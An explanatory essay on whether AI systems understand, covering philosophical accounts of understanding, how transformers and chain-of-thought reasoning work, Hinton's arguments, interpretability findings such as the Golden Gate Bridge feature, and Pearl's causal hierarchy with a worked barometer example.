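# Machine understanding: intuition, causal reasoning, and what transformers and chain-of-thought reasoning supply

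## What it means to ask whether a machine understands

Machine understanding is a topic in philosophy, psychology and computer science that concerns whether artificial intelligence systems grasp the subjects they deal with or only produce the answers that someone who grasped them would give. The question is older than today's chatbots, but large language models, the programs behind them, have made it pressing. People who agree on what these systems can do still disagree on whether they understand any of it. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who relies on a system for medical or legal work needs some idea of how it will behave on cases unlike those its makers tried. People tend to credit a system with understanding when they expect it to handle such cases.

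Suppose a program is trained to forecast storms from ten years of barometer readings and the weather that followed. When the needle falls, it predicts a storm, and it is usually right. Any sailor knows that moving the needle by hand would not bring rain, because low-pressure air causes both the needle's fall and the storm, and moving the needle doesn't change the air. But nobody touched the needle during those ten years, so the readings fit equally well with a world in which the needle itself causes the weather.

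The sailor's answer relies on an old idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains: if one thing really causes another, then changing the first in the right way should be a way of changing the second. Setting a variable from outside is called an *intervention*, and it differs from observing that the variable has that value. The program has only ever observed. It lacks nothing as a forecaster, but it has no means of working out how needle, air and rain depend on one another, and being able to work that out is close to what most philosophers mean by understanding.

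### The marks most philosophers accept

Philosophers usually start with the metaphor that understanding something means seeing how it hangs together, then try to explain what that seeing involves. Jonathan Kvanvig emphasises grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between the pieces of information in a subject. To Stephen Grimm, grasping a system means being able to work out how changing one part would, or would not, change the rest. Alison Hills ties understanding why something is true to a set of abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists these as following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, inferring the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion, and making both inferences in a similar case. Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic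 consequences without an exact calculation.

These accounts overlap a good deal. Someone who understands sees connections, can explain why, can handle new cases and can say what would happen if things were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the last two abilities with car mechanics, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The storm program works on new readings that arrive in the usual way, but fails when the question is about the effect of a change.

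Christoph Kelp is among those who deny that understanding requires drawing inferences or making predictions. He imagines an omniscient being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but does neither, and he says it surely understands. Someone who thinks these abilities are essential can reply that holding every true sentence is not yet understanding, but that is the point in dispute. The objection matters less for machines, because the only evidence about a machine comes from what it does and from inspecting its workings. A workable definition is that understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related, shown in explaining, predicting and handling new cases, though this leaves open what the grasp consists in.

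### Knowing facts, and being conscious

A child can learn from a parent that faulty wiring caused a fire without knowing how wiring starts fires. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this case to separate knowing from understanding. The child knows a true fact about a cause but cannot do anything with it. One tradition, going back at least to Aristotle, instead ties understanding to knowing causes. As Grimm describes it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, someone who knows that the coffee spilled comes to understand why it spilled by learning the cause. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues against most epistemologists that understanding is itself a kind of knowledge. On either view, memorising facts is not enough for understanding.

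This bears on how to examine a language model, which has been trained on more textbook sentences than any student has read. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose three levels of question. A what-question, such as what the charge of the electron is, tests access to information. A why-question tests the ability to build an explanation. A what-if question tests whether the examinee can use the explanation to infer what would have happened under other conditions. Scores on the three levels would place a system on a scale, which fits another point Wei stresses, that understanding comes in degrees. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands something, though the same answer would not be enough in an astrophysics seminar.

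Many philosophers treat consciousness as a separate matter from understanding. De Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found plenty of people who believed they understood how pedals drive a bicycle but were badly wrong. Barman and colleagues conclude that a test of understanding can ignore consciousness. However, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn, and some philosophers suspect that this gain requires conscious imagination. They may be right about some kinds of understanding, but this does little to explain the storm program's trouble with the needle, which has no obvious connection to what the program feels.

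### Right answers and how a system gets them

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two imagined systems, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances for one second, two seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affects the measured distances. Which system understands falling objects better?

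Someone who equates understanding with test performance has to pick LOOK-UP. Someone who cares about internal structure picks EQUATION, since it contains the dependence of distance on time and the table does not. But the person who cares about performance has a way out, which is to change the test. Ask about 2.5 seconds and EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres; LOOK-UP has no entry and returns nothing useful. So a score means little until one knows how the questions relate to what the system has already stored, and this difficulty attends nearly every experiment on language models, whose training text is too large for anyone to read. (John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers Chinese messages from a rulebook without knowing the language, presses a similar worry much harder.)

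Some accounts of understanding require both a suitable internal structure and good performance. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often understand by this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding does little to unify what it covers.

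### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the psychology of human reasoning. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans suggested in the 1970s that people have more than one way of reasoning about the same problem, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the idea famous. Fast thinking is automatic and relies on past experience, while slow thinking takes effort and proceeds step by step. A mechanic who hears a rattle and immediately names the worn part is thinking fast. Faced with an unfamiliar engine, the same mechanic thinks slowly, checking the fuel and then the spark to rule out possible causes.

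*Intuition* here means fast judgement from learned patterns, without explicit intermediate steps. Whether it can amount to understanding is an old question about people. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can get the answer right without being able to give their reasons. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to articulate reasons, so on her view this skill might count as knowledge but not as understanding. Grimm allows that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate.

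Psychologists drew the distinction between fast and slow thinking from people's errors, response times and reported effort. A language model that answers at once resembles a person thinking fast, and one that first writes out its working resembles a person thinking slowly. These resemblances are in behaviour, and whether they extend further depends on what happens inside the model.

### How a transformer works

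The transformer, published by researchers at Google in 2017, is the neural network design behind today's language models. A neural network is a long series of simple numerical operations governed by numbers called weights, which come from training rather than from a programmer. Suppose the model is processing the sentence "The needle fell because it was loose" and has reached the word "it".

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The network also tracks the order of the tokens. At this stage, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence.

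Attention then moves information between positions. The network computes a query from the vector at "it", and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including "it". These are also lists of numbers. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It then blends the values in those proportions and adds the result to the vector at "it". If "needle" gets a share of 0.8, most of the information added comes from "needle". Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. A model runs many of these attention operations in parallel.

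After attention, another set of operations transforms the vector at each position separately. These two steps make up a layer, and a large model stacks dozens of layers, so later layers work on vectors to which earlier ones have already added information. Every token passes through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. The network then uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

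The model is trained to do this on an enormous body of text, where each prediction can be checked against the actual next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Later rounds of training turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

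In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that we can infer little from a model's training objective about how the model fulfils it. They are right on this point, which they raise against the deflationary view that such a system only counts words. On that view, a model completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" because "dog" follows those words more often than "cat" does, and it does everything else the same way on a larger scale. But two students who both want high marks may get them by memorising past papers or by learning the subject, and we can't tell which from the marking scheme. To find out which method a transformer uses, we have to look inside it or devise questions that the two methods would answer differently.

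### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential steps to produce each token. Writing intermediate steps down gets around this limit. Suppose a ship carries 340 barrels of water and its crew uses 12 a day for 9 days. To give the remainder immediately, a model has to multiply and subtract in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 12 times 9 is 108, that result becomes part of the text, and later passes can use it through attention. They then only have to subtract 108 from 340, which gives 232.

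Text of this kind, with reasoning steps written before the answer, is called a *chain of thought*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just asked the model to think step by step. The extra text improved the results without any change to the model. This makes it less clear what a test measures, so Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model on its own from the same model with a person supplying such prompts, much as one might test a graduate's understanding of logic with or without pencil and paper.

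Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, companies have released *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of that method, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. Because the reward depends only on the answer, training can also reinforce bad steps. Reasoning models have still produced remarkable results. In May 2026, one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

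People who accept that result describe it in very different terms. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model reasons as a human would, while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the intermediate text to mumbling that jogs the memory. Quanta Magazine attributes part of the trouble to the names, and recalls the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, beginning with the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. "Reasoning model" and "thinking tokens" are the kind of names he had in mind. They may turn out to be accurate, but they aren't evidence that a model reasons or thinks.

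### Five positions and four questions

What would persuade someone about G0034 depends on what they think understanding is. Some hold that intuition, a trained sense for patterns, is already understanding if it is rich enough and carries over to new cases. Others require a causal model, which represents what causes what and can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, is sympathetic to this view and maintains that there is far more to intelligence than patterns in language. A third group thinks that intuition must be supplemented by deliberate step-by-step reasoning. A fourth denies that any amount of text processing could suffice, because words need *grounding*, a connection to the things they stand for, or because understanding needs a conscious mind. Others, including Beckmann and Queloz, reply that there are several kinds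 of understanding and that a machine may have one without another.

Part of this quarrel is about the word and no experiment will end it. A good part, though, turns on four questions of fact:

1. When a transformer gives right answers, has it learned the law behind the cases, or a collection of shortcuts that agree with the law on familiar ones?
2. Can language models say what an intervention would do, or what would have happened otherwise, when the training text does not already contain the answer?
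3. Is the written chain of thought *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, or could the model have reached the same answer without it?
4. How do the same systems come to solve problems that had defeated experts and yet fail, now and then, on ones that look easy?

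## The case that learned intuition is already understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, believes that language models already understand what people write to them. Critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. In an interview summarised by CEOInterviews, Hinton dismissed this as "complete nonsense" and said that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question." According to the abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, these models are "by far the best model we have of how people understand language".

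### Predicting the next word

Hinton's main argument is that training a model to predict the next word forces it to understand. He told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that a program can do a mediocre job of prediction by counting phrases, and so pick "chips" after "fish and". But counting helps little when the text so far is an unfamiliar question and the next word begins the answer. Hinton argues that a system has to understand the question to predict that word really well.

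Even if the best possible predictor would have to understand, real models are only good predictors, and a good predictor might rely on a large stock of shortcuts, as LOOK-UP did with falling objects. So Hinton has given a reason to expect that enough training will push a model towards understanding, but he hasn't proved that any particular model understands.

His second reason concerns size. Hinton estimates that a big language model has about a trillion connections, roughly 1% of the number in a human brain, yet holds thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. He thinks the model has to learn what distant subjects have in common to fit so much knowledge into so few connections. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, gives his favourite example. Hinton asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both are chain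 reactions, at very different scales of time and energy. The answer is good, but a single example can't rule out that the comparison was already in the training text.

### How much of human thinking is intuition

Whether models understand as people do depends on how people understand. Hinton offers a test in which you must choose between two absurd statements, that all dogs are male and all cats are female, or the reverse. Most men in his culture, he says, immediately find the first more natural, and no logic explains why. He thinks they answer by similarity, because their idea of a cat has more in common with their idea of a woman. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton adds that brains are very good at perception and quite good at analogy, but that people can't really reason until their teens. On this view, early AI researchers were wrong to begin by building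 programs around logic.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked those programs on similar grounds since the 1960s, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how adults acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience the driver starts to notice things the rules don't cover, like the sound of the engine, and eventually just sees when to change gear and does it. According to the Dreyfus brothers, experts have stopped using the rules, rather than learned to apply them faster. If so, programmers who interviewed experts and coded up their rules were getting what the experts remembered from being beginners, which would explain why the programs tended to perform worse than the experts.

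The brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan had to add numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he still more than held his own. If his skill had consisted of conscious analysis, the arithmetic should have ruined his play. Kaplan is only one player, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise is mostly deliberate calculation. It is also evidence against Zagzebski's requirement of articulate reasons, unless we say Kaplan didn't understand the positions he was winning.

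Dreyfus supports this case only in part, however. He thought that people can tell what matters because they have a body, needs and a place in a culture, and he doubted that a computer without these would generalise from its examples as people do. Hinton accepts Dreyfus's account of expertise but rejects this doubt.

### Words as bundles of features

Wright (2026) recalls that in 1983 most people in AI assumed that for a machine to use language, a person would have to build in the connection between words and meanings. Today's models start training with nothing like a dictionary. Hinton's explanation of how they learn meanings combines two theories. In one, the meaning of a word is a set of features. "Cat" is animate, furry, whiskered, a predator and possibly a pet, and "dog" shares most of these. In the other, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words in sentences. Hinton proposes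 that a network can learn the features by using them to predict the next word. It converts each word into features, lets the features of different words interact, and uses the result to predict the likely features of the next word.

In a transformer, attention does the second step, layer after layer, until the features of the words fit together. Hinton said in Hobart that understanding a sentence "consists of associating mutually compatible feature vectors with the words". He illustrated this with "She scrummed him with the frying pan." People can tell roughly what she did, even though they have never seen the verb before, because few meanings fit the surrounding words.

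Hinton also goes too far in saying that language models store no sentences, only features and the ways they interact. Beckmann and Queloz point to research suggesting that models can memorise pieces of their training text word for word. A model can store both memorised text and features, so finding features in it does not show that every answer comes from them.

### The family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton first showed that a network could learn features of this kind, using one small enough to inspect completely. He drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. Using twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, he wrote out the trees as 104 facts of three terms each, for example that Colin has an aunt, Jennifer. The network received the first two terms and had to produce the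 third. Where there were several right answers, as with Colin's two aunts, it had to produce all of them.

Each person and each relationship had a separate input unit, so at the input Colin was no more like his sister than like an Italian grandfather. The signal for the person then passed through a group of only six units, and the signal for the relationship through another six. Two further layers combined these signals and led to 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts by backpropagation, which uses calculus to find how the total error *E* at the outputs would change with each weight *w*. In its simplest form, it then changes every weight by −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, where ε is a small number.

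After 1,500 passes through the facts, Hinton looked at the six units for people. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with a middling level of activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of this was in the input. The features had emerged because they made the facts easier to predict. An aunt is usually one generation up and always of the same nationality, so a network with these features can go from "Colin" and "aunt" to "English, middle generation" and has few candidates left. (None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because each relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer.)

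Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had held back. He ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right once and three right the other time. Four questions are very few, but a system that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have been steered away from the right answers, because in training the person in each question had appeared with other people and never with the right answer. The network must have used something more like the structure of the families.

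R&D World quotes Hinton as saying that he introduced this model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology for language. In 1986 he was more guarded, and suggested describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what "old" means. He also wrote that backpropagation is quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain, and he told Mounk in 2025 that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to adjust its connections. His claim that models understand much as people do is therefore about the features and their interaction, and does not require models and brains to learn in the same way.

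### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A modern model is far too large to inspect the way Hinton inspected his six units, and its individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now look for *features*, which are directions in the network's internal activity. Each direction is a pattern across many neurons that represents some property or thing. A model can have many more features than neurons because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

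Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. They took the vector **x** that the model computes at each token halfway through its layers, and trained a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is constant, each **d** is a fixed direction and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalised both errors in the sum and large values of *f*, so nearly all the *f* values were zero. The biggest version had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Without specifying in advance what the autoencoder should find, the researchers read the passages on which a direction was most active. One direction was most active on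 mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

To see how specific the feature was, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly about it). Passages that activated the feature strongly were essentially all about the bridge. The feature also responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. It was the most active of all the features on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language they tried, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

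An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that calling the feature a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection to the name is fair, but it weakens the finding less, since the feature has less effect on what the model writes when it is only weakly active.

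Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model replied that it had none because it was an AI. The altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its cables. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a version with the feature turned up. The public could chat with it for a short time, and it kept returning to the bridge whatever the subject.

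Researchers later found features that respond to a wider range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz describe an "eye" feature, reported by Tarng and colleagues in 2025, that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in the typed face ":)" and code that draws an eye. These inputs have almost nothing in common on the surface, so a system that only counted which words occur together would have no obvious reason to group them.

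### Does a feature represent anything?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that a feature may only correlate with the bridge, as the barometer needle does with storms, while other parts of the model produce its output.

But when the researchers intervened on the feature, the model's behaviour changed in the matching way, so the feature is a cause of what the model writes about the bridge. That meets the first of two conditions for representation that Beckmann and Queloz take from recent philosophy. An internal state represents something if it helps cause the system's behaviour towards that thing, and if the system's use of the state explains why the system succeeds.

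The bridge experiment is weaker on the second condition, because ten times the normal maximum is far outside ordinary operation and claiming to be a bridge is not a success. A less famous result in the same study is stronger evidence. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on computer functions that add, including those that add only by calling another function. They gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and it correctly predicted the output 2. With the addition feature turned up, it predicted 3, as one would expect, and explained that the function returns the sum. The feature was also among the ten largest contributors when the model worked through ordinary programs that add, without any intervention. The feature therefore appears to help the model produce right answers.

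Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. A state that responds to Y is mistaken only if its function is to represent X. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training gives internal states such functions because it preserves those states for their useful effects, somewhat as natural selection preserves organs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, here a direction, from its content, the thing it stands for. Steering establishes a good deal about the vehicle, but less about whether the content is the bridge or only talk about the bridge, because the model's output is itself talk. The direction's response to photographs suggests that the content is the bridge, though this won't satisfy those who think meaning requires a different kind of contact with the world.

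The other difficulty is that when researchers ask for a larger set of directions, one feature often splits into several finer ones, and there is no agreed way to pick the right set. Williams and colleagues don't think there has to be a single right set. Biologists study organs and cells without asking which are the true parts of an animal. That seems right, but Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check how faithfully their features capture the model's computations.

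### When surface and structure diverge

The other objection is that intuition itself can be shallow. When told that a boat carries a captain and 35 sheep and asked how old the captain is, many children of ten or eleven say 35, Hinton notes, because it is the only number they have and a plausible age for a captain. The question looks like an arithmetic problem, so people relying on learned patterns treat it as one. AI systems sometimes make similar mistakes. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that when his own thinking resembles autocomplete, he is still thinking, but in a shallow way that is closer to pattern-matching than to logical reasoning.

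Hinton replies that people do this too, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. He says the same about the false statements that models produce fluently. John Dean, testifying under oath about Watergate without knowing that tapes existed, described meetings that never took place, with details that fitted what he knew. Even the family-tree network made errors of a recognisably human kind, with a slight tendency on each held-back question to activate the person in the same position in the other family. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, adds that something can think without being able to think as Einstein could.

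This is a good answer to anyone who treats one silly mistake as proof that a system understands nothing, but it is a much weaker defence of intuition than the reply about features. Templeton and colleagues' experiment could have failed, because turning the feature up might have produced no change or a meaningless one. The comparison with people shows only that machines and people share a weakness, and we would naturally say that a child who answers that the captain is 35 has not understood the question. The comparison also doesn't show that machines make such mistakes as rarely as people, or recover from them as well.

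It also leaves out how people correct themselves. Hinton does not think intuition can do this alone. He told Mounk that reasoning is very important for tuning intuitions, and gave the example of a five-year-old who feels sure there must be a biggest number, but then thinks of adding one to it.

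## The case that understanding requires a causal model

The five-year-old who adds one to the biggest number is asking what would follow if something were different. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known argument that a sense for patterns cannot answer such questions in general. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), he calls a grasp of cause and effect necessary, but not sufficient, for human-level intelligence. He wants machines to have a compact model of their surroundings that they can alter in imagination, so that they can answer "What if I make it happen?" and "What if I had acted differently?" Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that deep learning, for all its achievements, was still "curve fitting".

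### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, according to the information it takes to answer them.

Questions about *seeing* concern what we can infer about one thing from observing another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can work this out from its receipts. Pearl writes the probability of *y*, given that we observe *x*, as P(*y* | *x*).

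Questions about *doing* concern the effects of an intervention, such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price. The receipts may include days with a high price, but whatever raised the price on those days, perhaps a shortage, may also have changed what customers did. Pearl writes P(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when someone sets *x* from outside.

Questions about *imagining* are counterfactual, which means they concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? An experiment on other students could measure the average effect of finishing, but not the effect on Joe, because no one can observe what he would have earned.

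A complete causal model can answer questions at all three levels. In Pearl's version, the structural causal model, an equation gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. To find the effect of an action, we replace the equation for the variable we want to set with our chosen value. To imagine how a past case might have gone, we first use what happened to infer the probable values of the background factors. We then keep those values fixed, replace the equation and recompute.

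### The barometer in numbers

Suppose the storm program's readings come from a world where air pressure is low half the time. The needle falls with probability 0.9 if pressure is low and 0.1 if not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 if pressure is low and 0.1 if not. The needle and the storm are connected only through air pressure.

Someone who sees the needle fall learns something about the air. The needle falls half the time overall, and pressure is low in nine out of ten of those cases, so

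P(storm | needle falls) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the air. Pressure is still low with probability 0.5, so

P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

which is simply how often storms come.

In a rival model, the needle falls half the time for no particular reason and its position causes the weather. A storm follows with probability 0.73 if the needle has fallen and 0.17 if it hasn't.

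| | Pressure causes both | Needle causes storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle falls and storm comes | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Needle falls, no storm | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Needle stays up and storm comes | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Needle stays up, no storm | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Chance of storm, needle forced down | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Chance of storm, needle held up | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe of the needle and the storm without touching the needle, so more readings would not show which is right. Recording the pressure as well doesn't help, because a model in which the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm fits all three sets of readings perfectly and still gives 0.73 for the forced needle. We can rule such models out with knowledge from elsewhere, such as the fact that a light needle behind glass can't change the atmospheric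 pressure.

In this example, confusing seeing with doing makes a useless action look effective, but it can also make a harmful one look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary hospital where the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. Yet 25% of patients would survive if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if it gave the drug to no one. Survival was higher among those who took the drug because the doctors had been good at picking the patients it would help.

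### Woodward on explanation

Pearl's argument is about intelligence, but explanation connects it to understanding. Many philosophers agree with Michael Strevens, whom Wei quotes, that there is "No understanding without explanation". The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation must answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Low pressure helps explain a storm because, with high pressure, the chance of a storm would have been 0.1 instead of 0.8. The barometer's falling needle does not explain the storm, because holding the needle up would not have changed the chance of a storm.

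This is why explanation, unlike prediction, has a direction. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But only the height explains the shadow, because lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, whereas lengthening the shadow, say by waiting until evening, doesn't change the pole.

For Woodward, an intervention on the needle can affect the storm only through the needle. Lowering the air pressure over the whole county would bring down the needle and cause a storm, but that wouldn't show that needles cause storms. He doesn't require a relationship to hold under every intervention. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is great enough to deform it. The rule still explains the stretching below that point because it holds under a good range of interventions, whereas the storm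 program's rule fails as soon as anyone moves the needle.

Wei mentions a scientist who has identified oxygen as the decisive factor in a reaction but doesn't understand why the reaction depends on it. One might object that understanding therefore takes more than knowing what depends on what, but I think Woodward's account can accommodate this case. The scientist can answer one what-if question (no oxygen, no reaction) but not the many others that knowing the mechanism would settle, such as what another gas would do. On this account, understanding grows with the range of such questions someone can answer, which fits Wei's point that it comes in degrees.

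### Recognising patterns and building models

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman applied a similar view to the neural networks of the time. They contrasted learning as finding patterns that allow good predictions with learning as building a causal model that explains the observations and has uses beyond prediction. They thought people mostly build causal models from infancy, helped by an early intuitive grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals.

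Lake and colleagues' best illustration is the video game *Frostbite*, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After about 924 hours of play, a DeepMind network scored less than a tenth as much as a person with two hours' practice. Later versions came close to the human score, but still after hundreds of hours. The difference in practice time now looks less fundamental than it did, because in 2021 a program called EfficientZero roughly matched human testers on the median of 26 Atari games after two hours of play. However, EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to plan, much as they had recommended.

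Their other observation about *Frostbite* has held up better. Someone who can play the game can also try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points, without relearning it. A player who knows what each move does can use that knowledge for any goal, but one who has only learned which moves tend to raise the score can't, because what they learned is specific to that goal.

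### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the barometer and its rival are a typical pair rather than a contrived one. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that complete information at one of Pearl's levels is almost never enough to answer all the questions at the level above.

Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because for any causal model there is another that matches it on every observation but predicts a different result for some intervention.

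In a few cases, experiments are enough to work out what would have happened had we acted differently. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, for example, we can learn from experiments with the switch whether the lamp would have been on at any past occasion had the switch been set differently. But these cases are so rare that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

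Experiments usually leave some counterfactual questions unanswered, as a drug trial can show. Suppose half the treated patients recover and the rest die, and the same happens among the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, so that each patient would recover under one condition and die under the other. No trial could tell these possibilities apart. Yet they give different answers about a patient who took the drug and died. If the drug does nothing, the patient would have died anyway, but if it saves some and kills others, the patient would have lived without it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) uses different mathematics to reach a related conclusion, that no experiment can verify a hypothesis strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference of this kind.

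### What follows for a system trained on text

The theorem implies that if the storm program learns only from readings that nobody has interfered with, nothing in its data can favour 0.45 over 0.73. A bigger network, more data or more computing time would not help. Pearl adds that a cleverer training objective would not help either if it refers only to the data.

It is tempting to apply the same reasoning to a language model, which also learns passively. But a language model learns from text, and text is not a set of weather readings. The sentence "I pushed the needle down and the sky stayed clear" is something the model merely observes, yet it reports an experiment. Other sentences state causal facts outright, and textbooks contain a great many of both. So text can carry information about doing, and the theorem places no limit on what a learner can get from data that already contain such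 information. (The theorem still applies to causal facts that nobody has written down. If text about some subject records only what happened, a model has to guess what an intervention would do.)

Pearl himself, in an interview with Amstat News (2023), distinguished learning from data on actual firing squads from learning from texts about causal relationships. *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the stronger claim that a system can surely learn causality if it can act for itself or if its data describe causality in the abstract. A commenter there points out that Pearl has kept his framework and changed his mind only about how machine learning fits into it. That seems right, since the theorem was always about information, and Pearl changed his view of what information text contains.

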